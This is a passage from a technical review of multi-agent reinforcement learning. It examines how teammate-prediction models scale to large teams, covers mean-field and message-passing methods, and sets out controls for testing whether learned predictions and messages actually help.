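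Jing and colleagues also gave AD and DPT the partner's actions as an extra input, but the models evidently needed more than this. On the layout with the worst results, it raised AD's average from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT's from −15.9 to −11.8, still below random play. On two other layouts it made little difference.

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar limit when a team's opponents changed strategy. Teams that had won nearly every battle won far fewer after the change. Training them against varied opponents, with a network that inferred the opponents' type, did not solve the problem. Agents that recognised the new situation still did not know how to respond to it. TBS avoids this difficulty by training a response to each group in advance, but it has no suitable response when a partner fits none of the groups.

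## When the team grows

In a larger team, each agent has more teammates to model and is less likely to predict all of them correctly at the same time.

### What grows, and how fast

If every agent models every other, a team of $n$ agents makes $n(n-1)$ predictions per step. The table also shows the number of joint actions if each agent has five actions, and the chance that an agent is right about every teammate if each prediction is independently right 90 per cent of the time.

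| Agents | Predictions per step | Joint actions | Chance of being right about every teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 625 | 73% |
| 10 | 90 | 9.8 million | 39% |
| 27 | 702 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 0.003% |

The total number of predictions grows with the square of the team's size. If every agent has its own processor, though, the number each agent makes grows only in proportion to the team, reaching 99 in a team of 100. The number of joint actions grows exponentially, so no method can list them all for a large team. The number of possible communication patterns grows even faster. Vora and colleagues count $2^{n(n-1)}$ ways to choose who messages whom among $n$ agents, which is 4,096 for four agents and about $10^{27}$ for ten.

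The last column can be too pessimistic, because errors often share a cause. Suppose all of an agent's teammates retreat at one step in ten because of an enemy the agent cannot see. The agent is wrong about all of them at those steps. If it is right about all of them at the other steps, it predicts the whole team correctly 90 per cent of the time, however large the team is.

Assuming that prediction errors are independent can also overestimate the chance of predicting every teammate correctly. Suppose exactly one of ten teammates goes ahead to scout, and the agent cannot tell which. If it predicts that each will stay, its predictions are 90 per cent accurate, but it is never right about all ten. Accuracy per teammate may also fall in a larger team, where more teammates are out of view. However, an agent rarely needs to be right about everyone, since a mistake about a distant teammate may not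 affect its choice.

### One network for every pair

A designer can avoid training thousands of separate models by sharing one encoder across all pairs, as MAIC does. The shared encoder also gets more training data as the team grows. A 60-step episode yields 1,200 examples with five agents and 42,120 with 27. But 27 agents still have to run the encoder 702 times per step, and a single network has to fit every teammate's behaviour.

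Walden and colleagues share networks by type of agent. They train one module for each pairing of an observing type with an observed type, so a game with predators and prey needs at most four modules for observing other agents. Giving each agent a separate network that predicted everyone's actions would take $n \times (n \times |A|)$ outputs in total, where $n$ is the number of agents and $|A|$ is the number of actions, or 50,000 outputs for 100 agents with five actions. Each module receives only the part of the observation that concerns the observed agent, so it cannot learn habits that distinguish two agents of the same type unless those habits show in that data.

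Yuan and colleagues tested MAIC on a SMAC map where 27 marines face 30. MAIC clearly outperformed the other methods, and NDQ failed. However, their ablations of the teammate model used maps with ten and two allied units, so they do not show how much the model contributes in a team of 27. Yuan and colleagues warn that modelling each teammate may be intractable with hundreds or thousands of agents, and suggest grouping as a possible solution.

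#### Changing the team's size after training

A shared model can also work in teams of a new size if its inputs do not depend on the number of agents. ToM2C's sensors reuse one sub-model for every teammate and give it that teammate's position and direction. An attention layer combines information about any number of targets.

Wang and colleagues trained ToM2C with four sensors and five targets, then tested it without further training in 81 settings, with two to ten of each. The ratio of its coverage to that of the one-step search program was about 0.94 in the training setting and stayed near 1 across the others. This ratio also varied less than HiT-MAC's.

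Dividing by the search program's coverage partly corrects for some settings being harder than others, but it can hide a weakness both methods share, such as poor planning beyond the next step. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test without the teammate model, so the attention layers may account for much of the transfer. The method also relies on all the sensors being alike, and ten sensors make only 90 predictions per step.

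### Modelling only a few teammates

An agent can consider only the teammates that matter most. AIM's accuracy filter keeps $k$ teammates for each agent. On four of the hardest SMAC maps, Wu and colleagues found that the win rate rose as $k$ increased, then fell. They explain that extra teammates add useful information at first but eventually become redundant. If the accuracy scores work as intended, the agent also reconstructs each added teammate's view less accurately than the views of those already kept, so the fall could come from reconstruction errors as much as from redundancy.

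This filter reduces the information that enters the agent's decision more than it reduces computation, because AIM reconstructs every teammate's view and scores all $n^2$ pairs before it discards any. A team of 100 needs 10,000 scores. Choosing teammates by distance before modelling them would take less computation. If each of 100 agents modelled only its four nearest teammates, they would make 400 predictions instead of 9,900, but an agent could then miss a distant teammate whose action is decisive.

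A fixed $k$ is also the same for an agent in a crowd as for an agent on its own. Wu and colleagues leave the choice of $k$ during play to future work.

### Modelling the average neighbour

Mean-field methods replace an agent's neighbours with a single average one. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, begin by assuming that agent $i$'s action value is an average over pairs:

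$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{k \in N_i} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours. They write each neighbour's action as a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The average of these lists, $\bar{a}_i$, gives the fraction of neighbours that took each action.

They then expand each pair's value around this average. The first-order terms cancel, because the neighbours' differences from their own average add up to zero. Yang and colleagues treat the second-order terms as small fluctuations and drop them, which leaves

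$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i).$$

With five possible actions, the network receives five fractions whether the agent has four neighbours or 400.

Dropping the second-order terms need not lose anything when agents choose from a list of actions. If the same pair function applies to every neighbour, its average can be computed from the fractions of neighbours that took each action. The main limitation is the assumption that every neighbour matters in the same way.

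For example, suppose an agent at one end of a load has four neighbours, and only one of them holds the other end. Exactly one neighbour is about to lift, and each is equally likely to do so. From the fractions, the agent can tell only that a quarter of its neighbours will lift, so lifting is worth $0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 0.5 = -0.125$, and the agent waits and earns 0. If it knew which neighbour was about to lift, it would lift only when that neighbour held the other end, and would earn 0.25 on average.

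#### Observing or predicting the average

Agents in the original method respond to their neighbours' average action at the previous step, without predicting what the neighbours will do next. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that this can delay their reactions. The agents also need to know what all their neighbours did. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) argues that agents with partial views need to select which neighbours matter.

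A teammate model could predict the fractions from the agent's local history. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) proposes a related estimator for an opposing team, because exact knowledge of a whole population is rarely available.

Averages can become easier to predict as the team grows. If each neighbour independently lifts with probability 0.3, the fraction that lifts has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points with four neighbours and 4.6 with 100. But if a shared signal makes them all lift or all wait, the standard deviation is 46 points however many there are. The analysis in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) therefore has to assume that neighbours act independently once the population's average strategy is known. Tracking their actual correlations is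 generally intractable in a large population.

#### Results with up to 1,000 agents

Yang and colleagues tested their mean-field methods in a game where each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and the reward is highest when the numbers add up to about 445. With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, both mean-field methods learned good choices, while four others, including a variant of MADDPG, failed to learn.

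This game suits mean-field methods because the reward depends only on the total, not on who picks which number. The three versions differ in how much reward random choices earn, as well as in the number of agents. With 100 agents, random choices already add up to about 450. With 1,000, they add up to about 4,500, where the reward is practically zero, so the agents have almost nothing to learn from at first.

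In a battle between two armies of 64 agents, mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning by a wide margin. But independent Q-learning did far better than mean-field actor-critic, so knowing the average action did not make up for a less suitable learning algorithm. The methods ranked the same way with 8, 144 and 256 agents per side.

Later methods restore some of the detail that averaging removes. *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025) gives each agent one average for its own group and a weighted combination of the averages for other groups, and lets the groups change over time. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) adds an attention layer that picks out the most relevant agents. The survey *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies combining local detail with group averages as an open research direction.

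### Modelling the teammates' combined effect

When a team works on one object, an agent may need to know only what its teammates are jointly doing to that object. In *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) study three robot arms that lift a disk together. Each arm has three moving joints, so predicting the other two arms' motions takes six numbers, and with ten arms it would take 27. Their Collective Influence Estimation Network (CIEN) outputs two numbers however many arms there are.

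In simulation, arms with CIEN learned to lift the disk to the target height in nine of ten training runs, without communicating. A single controller for all three arms succeeded in all ten. Arms that lacked CIEN but saw the same disk did much worse.

The two numbers probably don't describe what the other arms are doing. The network's only inputs are the disk's height and tilt, which the arm's policy also receives, and it is trained to raise the arm's own estimated action value. No loss compares the output with the teammates' movements or their effect on the disk. The network may help by making the policy easier to train. Luo and colleagues call the method scalable because its size stays fixed, but they tested it only with three arms.

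### Passing intentions between neighbours

In some large teams, each agent's reward depends on only a few others. A traffic light, for example, mostly affects queues at nearby junctions. Qu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this structure in a method first called Intention Propagation. They assume that agent $i$'s reward depends on the state, its own action and its neighbours' actions.

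Given this assumption, and an objective that also rewards some randomness, they prove that the best joint policy breaks up into local terms. When the rewards involve at most two agents at a time, it has the form

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left( \sum_i \psi_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j) \right).$$

The function $\psi_i$ scores agent $i$'s own action, $\psi_{ij}$ scores how well two neighbours' actions fit together, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Drawing a joint action from this distribution is still hard, so the method approximates it with a separate distribution $q_i$ for each agent. Each agent repeatedly updates its distribution using those of its neighbours:

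$$\log q_i(a_i) \leftarrow c_i + \psi_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{j \in N_i} \sum_{a_j} q_j(a_j)\, \psi_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j),$$

where $c_i$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last term is the familiar average over a teammate's likely actions, with the probabilities supplied by the teammate itself.

Suppose three traffic lights, A, B and C, stand in a row, and each can favour either the main road or the side roads. Light A has a score of 2 for the main road, B and C have no preference, and each pair of neighbours scores 2 if both favour the same roads. The table shows each light's probability of favouring the main road if all three update at the same time.

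| | Light A | Light B | Light C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any messages | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one round | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Light C responds to A's preference even though the two never exchange messages. But influence travels only one link per round, so a light ten junctions away from A would not respond until the tenth round.

In practice, the agents pass learned vectors instead of probabilities, and neural networks replace the exact update. Qu and colleagues found that two rounds were enough in most of their tasks. In tasks where agents move around, each exchanged messages with its four or eight nearest neighbours.

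#### From 30 to 1,225 agents

Qu and colleagues compared the method with seven others, including mean-field Q-learning, using five training runs each. It outperformed the others with 30 agents in cooperative navigation and with 100 in a version where agents differ in size. In traffic control, the reward is the negative of the average travel time. With 100 junctions, the method scored −465, compared with −1,210 for DGN, which shares information about neighbours' states. With 1,225 junctions, it scored about −569, and the runner-up scored about −4,660.

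On a road grid, each junction has at most four neighbours, so two rounds of communication among 1,225 junctions take at most 9,800 messages. Modelling every ordered pair would take almost 1.5 million predictions. In an ablation, linking the lights along the roads worked better than linking every light to every other, so in this task restricting links to neighbours improved performance as well as reducing the number of messages.

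These results depend on rewards that the designer can assign locally, such as the delay around one junction. A team with a single shared reward, as in a SMAC battle, has no local rewards, and a distant agent's action may decide the outcome. The agents must also exchange messages before every action, so the method does not help a team that has lost its connection.

### Recent tests with up to 100 agents

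Vora and colleagues trained SCoUT directly in teams of 20 to 100. In their battle tests, they set the number of groups to the square root of the team's size, so a team of 100 has ten groups, and the centralised critic outputs ten group values instead of 100 individual ones. Each agent's value is a mixture of the group values, weighted by how strongly the agent belongs to each group.

SCoUT won every test battle with 20, 64, 81 and 100 agents per side. ExpoComm, which sends messages along a preset pattern of links that changes over time, won none with 20 agents but 95 to 96 per cent at the larger sizes, so larger battles were not harder for every method. CommFormer, which uses attention to combine messages, won none at any size, though it completed only about 50 and 35 per cent of its planned training steps with 81 and 100 agents.

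In a second task, agents had to surround evaders, with two evaders for every five pursuers. The table shows the percentage of evaders caught.

| Pursuers | SCoUT | SCoUT without groups | ExpoComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 57 | 86 |
| 40 | 93 | 10 | 58 |
| 60 | 89 | 14 | 62 |
| 80 | 90 | 37 | 72 |
| 100 | 88 | 41 | 69 |

Grouping clearly helped, but removing it also disabled the group-based critic, so the comparison does not show whether the gain came from better messages or better value estimates. SCoUT caught every evader in 70 per cent of episodes with 20 pursuers, but in none with 100.

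SCoUT's agents do not predict one another's actions, so these results support grouping in large teams but not teammate modelling. There appears to be no test from 2025 or 2026 of a model that predicts each teammate's action in a team of more than about 30 agents. MAIC, from 2022, was tested close to that size, in a battle with 27 marines.

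## Testing whether the teammate model helps

A teammate model adds parameters, an extra training loss and often a way to address teammates individually. Any of these could raise the team's reward even if the predictions don't help, so testing the predictions requires changing one thing at a time.

### Five controls, in order

1. **An equally large network without the model.** Retrain the team from scratch with the spare parameters in the ordinary network, the same inputs and the same effort spent on tuning. If this team does as well, the gain came from size. For a method like MAIC, the replacement network should still receive the teammate's identity, or the control will also remove targeted messages.
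2. **Shuffled or constant predictions.** Keep the whole architecture, but feed the agent predictions from a different episode, or each teammate's average action frequencies. If the reward holds up, the gain did not depend on accurate predictions.
3. **True teammate actions in place of predictions.** This gives a rough upper limit. If the team gains nothing even from the truth, a weak predictor cannot be to blame.
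4. **No messages at all when acting.** If a silent team does as well, the task does not require the messages.
5. **Random messages at the same rate.** If these work equally well, the benefit does not come from the choice of recipient or the content.

In the load example, a teammate model that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts "lift" on 38 per cent of occasions. The second and third controls would give these results:

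| What the first agent receives | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A constant prediction of 0.3 | 0 |
| The model's predictions | 0.17 |
| The same predictions, shuffled between episodes | −0.02 |
| The teammate's true action | 0.30 |

The model therefore achieves 57 per cent of the possible gain. The shuffled version does slightly worse than the constant because the agent still acts on the predictions. An agent retrained with shuffled predictions would learn to ignore them and earn 0. Shuffling predictions in a trained team shows whether the team relies on them, while retraining shows whether accurate predictions improve performance. Each shuffled prediction should be for the same teammate and time step as the one it replaces, so that shuffling removes only information specific to the situation.

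When agents act simultaneously, the tester can let the teammates choose their actions first and then reveal those actions to one agent at a time. The result is only a rough upper limit on how much a teammate model can help, because a latent vector that captures a teammate's goal may help more than knowing its next action.

The fourth control can also be run in two ways, by muting a trained team or by training a second team without the channel from the start. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, recommend the second. They warn that muting can mislead, because a receiver may fail on the unfamiliar inputs even if the messages it received in training never contained anything useful.

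For the fifth control, the tester can randomise the recipients, as in I2C's random-communication control, or the contents.

Few published methods have undergone every test on the list. In the main AIM experiments, Wu and colleagues did not shuffle the predictions or replace them with true actions, so their ablations do not show that accurate prediction caused the gain.

### Signalling and listening

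A message can be informative and still have no effect. Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from *positive listening*, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour.

Pairs of agents trained on matrix games with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs and could send a symbol before acting. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action for three game sizes.

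| Training set-up | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace all messages before they arrive | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, no message could have influenced any agent, yet the agents signalled as much as before. This happened because each agent's messages and actions came from the same hidden layers. Those layers learn to separate situations by the action they call for, so even an untrained message output tends to match the action. When messages and actions came from separate networks, most of the signalling disappeared.

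Messages barely affected what the ordinary agents did either. When Lowe and colleagues changed the messages, the receiver's action probabilities stayed almost the same in 89 per cent of the smallest games and about 98 per cent or more of the larger ones. These agents had partly conflicting rewards and no private information, so they had less reason to use messages than a team would have. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common it is for agents in teams to ignore messages.

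Testing for listening requires an intervention. The tester holds the receiver's local history $h_j$ fixed, swaps in different messages, and measures

$$C = \sum_m p(m)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_j(\cdot \mid h_j, m)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}_j(\cdot \mid h_j)\big),$$

where $p(m)$ is how often the test uses message $m$ and $\bar{\pi}_j$ is the receiver's policy averaged over those messages. If a receiver lifts with probability 0.9 after one message and 0.1 after another, and the test uses both equally often, $C$ is 0.37. A receiver that ignores its messages scores 0. The messages should come from many situations, because a sender that always sends the same one in the present situation would also produce a score of 0.

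Merely observing the agents is less reliable. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a classifier to predict a receiver's actions from its incoming messages. But if two units both see an enemy, one reports it, and the other retreats because of what it saw itself, the classifier could predict the retreat from the report even though the report didn't cause it.

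Listening also does not guarantee better play, since a receiver that follows bad advice is still listening, so the tester has to compare rewards as well. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter definition.

### A controlled test of learned messages

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) applied several of these controls to pairs of simulated robots. In each pair, one robot sees a variable with four possible values, and the other must act on that value without seeing it. There are three arenas: a drone guides a ground vehicle, two arms move a shared object, and two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles.

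The learned sender and a hand-written sender could each send two bits per decision, just enough to identify one of four values. The table gives the average success rate over 25 training runs, in per cent.

| Messages | Drone and vehicle | Two arms | Two humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 49.4 | 99.9 |
| Learned, two bits | 98.3 | 56.2 | 100.0 |
| Hand-written, two bits | 99.9 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
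| No limit on bits | 100.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

Messages did not help the humanoids, which Chauhan and Bera attribute to the handles, through which each robot can feel what the other is doing. With the two arms, the learned messages brought no clear improvement over sending none, although the hand-written sender shows that two bits were enough to help. A tester who had compared only learned messages with no messages might have concluded that the arms' task did not need communication.

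Another learning method, RIAL, reached 69.1 per cent with the arms, so the failure was partly specific to the method. Success also rose to 85.7 per cent when the learned sender started with a receiver that already understood the hand-written code. That team also started with trained movements and had twice as much training, so the improvement overstates the benefit of a competent receiver. Chauhan and Bera conclude that reinforcement learning could use a good code but struggled to discover one.

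The trained silent drone team had a success rate of zero, but a hand-written controller without messages succeeded in 24.2 per cent of episodes. The trained team was therefore far from the best possible without messages, and using it as the baseline makes messages look more useful. Learned messages added 74 points over the controller, compared with 98 over the trained silent team.

Chauhan and Bera also swapped partners among the 25 drone-and-vehicle teams. Success fell from 98.0 to 14.4 per cent, below that of the controller that received no messages. Translating one team's symbols into another's recovered at most 17 per cent of the loss. A shuffled translation, which should have recovered nothing, recovered 9 per cent, so part of that improvement may be an artefact.

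### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Two papers tested the same methods on cooperative navigation with seven agents and seven landmarks. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | I2C paper (Ding and colleagues) | ToM2C paper (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| I2C | −0.73 | −1.59 |
| MADDPG | −1.26 | −2.75 |
| TarMAC | −2.93 | −2.14 |

No conversion factor can turn the first paper's scores into the second's. The scores for I2C and MADDPG are both about 2.2 times as far from zero in the second paper, but TarMAC's score is better there, and it beats MADDPG instead of losing to it.

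The papers differ in several ways that could matter:

- **Views.** Ding and colleagues let each agent see the three nearest agents and three nearest landmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the input as the positions of visible agents and landmarks, along with the agents' velocities.
- **Episodes.** They last 40 steps in the first paper and 100 in the second.
- **Tuning.** Wang and colleagues ran I2C's public code with ToM2C's learning rate and discount factor. That changed the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.9. They wrote their own version of TarMAC because its inventors had released no code.
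- **Training length.** ToM2C trained for up to 3 million steps, while the settings listed for I2C give no total.
- **Scoring.** Ding and colleagues plot the "final reward" for this task. Wang and colleagues list only the "reward", which could be an average over the episode.

Training length alone can change whether a method appears to work. In Chauhan and Bera's experiments, one learned channel looked like a failure when its success rate was 38 per cent, but it reached 98 per cent by 13 million steps. To compare methods fairly, researchers should therefore first check that each rerun reproduces its published result in the original setting, then run every method in the same environment with equal tuning.

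Scores are easier to interpret between a floor and a ceiling. *HiComm* uses agents with partial views and no messages as the floor and agents that observe everything as the ceiling, and also compares how much information methods send at equal performance. The share of the gap that a method closes is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

In the SMACv2 tests by Bae and colleagues, MAIC closed 68, 44 and 72 per cent of the gap between ordinary QMIX and QMIX with the full state. But LMAC scored higher than QMIX with the full state on all three tasks, so that score is another baseline rather than an upper limit, and the team that set it may have learned badly. The gap is also small, which makes the percentages very sensitive to noise.

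Recent reviews do not make up for the lack of compatible experiments. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) compared 29 publications and found no method that was best for every problem. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) assumes that agents have no explicit communication channel, so it cannot check the results of methods that use one. There still appears to be no broad independent replication of learned communication.

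### Whether the benchmark needs a teammate model

Good predictions give agents no advantage on a benchmark they can win by repeating a routine. Ellis and colleagues trained blind SMAC agents, which received only their identity and the current time step and so saw neither enemies nor teammates. With the MAPPO algorithm, blind agents did as well as sighted ones on maps such as 2s3z and 3s5z. Between them, blind MAPPO and blind QMIX agents failed to learn a good policy on only four SMAC maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

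MAIC's ablations used MMM2 and 2c_vs_64zg, and its pruning test used MMM2. Blind QMIX agents performed well on both maps, so neither is a demanding test of what agents know about one another. AIM's large lead over QMIX on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z is better evidence that teammate modelling helps, because a fixed routine did not work on those maps.

SMACv2 randomises units and starting positions, and gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range. Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps, so agents need to observe the battle. However, having the full state helped only slightly in Bae and colleagues' tests, which suggests that agents may still need little information from their teammates.

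SMACv2 also includes a harder variant, the extended partial observability challenge, which is better for testing messages because an agent can see enemies that its teammates can't. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it. In the strictest version, that enemy stays invisible to the other agents even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach modest win rates in this version, but came close to solving some of the tasks when every agent could see the enemies within its range, so the missing information clearly matters.

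#### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) compared standard agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from seven groups of tasks. Memory significantly improved returns in only 16 scenarios, including all 12 maps in SMAX (a faster imitation of SMAC and SMACv2) and all three tasks in the family that includes cooperative navigation. It brought no significant gain on any of the 16 Overcooked layouts. Even where memory helps, agents may be using it to count steps or track enemies, so the gains do not show that agents need to model their teammates.

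A second measure asks how much one agent's history reveals about a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history reveals:

$$I(h_i; a_j \mid h_j).$$

Tessera and colleagues detected such information in 26 scenarios, including 67 per cent of the SMAC-style maps and the same share of the SMACv2-style maps. They suggest that the SMACv2 redesign may not have made private information more important, as it was meant to.

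This finding is weaker than it looks, because agents that act separately choose $a_j$ using only $h_j$ and chance, so the true value of this quantity is zero. A positive estimate probably means that the estimator did not fully account for $h_j$. Tessera and colleagues compare their estimates with those from shuffled actions, but shuffling also destroys the link between $a_j$ and $h_j$, so the comparison cannot reveal this error. A more direct test would be to give agents their teammates' observations, retrain them, and check whether the reward rises.

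### How many training runs are enough

Ding and colleagues used three training runs per method, as did Ellis and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used five, Tessera and colleagues ten, and Chauhan and Bera 25. Three or five runs can be too few to detect even a large difference. In the two-arm arena, the hand-written sender beat the learned one by 37.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±12.5. If the results varied as much between runs, the interval would be about ±38 with five runs and ±75 with three, and both intervals would include zero.

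The average can also be a score that runs hardly ever produce. Results with the two arms fell into two clusters, so Chauhan and Bera also report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. It was 100 per cent for the hand-written sender and 48.2 per cent for the learned one, while the ordinary means were 93.6 and 56.2 per cent. Both averages need an interval based on separate training runs, not on extra test episodes.

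Using the same random seeds for every version lets the tester compare results in pairs. A report of the test should also give the largest effect that the data still allow. Chauhan and Bera found that learned messages raised success with the two arms by 6.8 points over silence. The difference was not significant, but its upper bound was 20.2 points, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

### Tracing a fault

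The table matches common symptoms to their likely causes and to a test that would help confirm each one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are accurate, but the reward does not rise | The predictions never change the agent's choice, or its ordinary action values already reflect them | Supply true actions. If the reward still does not rise, try a task where the best action depends on the teammate's |
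| The gain survives shuffled predictions | The larger network or the extra training loss causes it | Retrain an equally large network, then keep the prediction loss but disconnect the predictions from the action values |
| Performance collapses with a new partner | The team uses a private code, or the model has learned only its old partners' habits | Play with the new partner with and without messages, and measure the model's cross-entropy on that partner |
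| Messages reveal the sender's next action, but the reward is the same without them | The receiver does not listen, or already knows what the messages contain | Swap messages while holding the receiver's history fixed |
| Muting a trained team ruins it, but a team trained in silence does just as well | The receivers depend on familiar inputs, not on the information in them | Replace each message with one from another episode instead of zeros |
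| Learned messages do no better than silence | The task needs no messages, or training has not found a useful code | Try a hand-written sender with the same number of bits |
| The model predicts equally well at any distance, and the team nearly always wins | The team repeats a memorised routine | Train agents that see only the time step, then randomise the starting positions |
| A rival method scores far below its published result | Its settings or training length do not suit the new environment | Reproduce the published result first, then tune every method equally |
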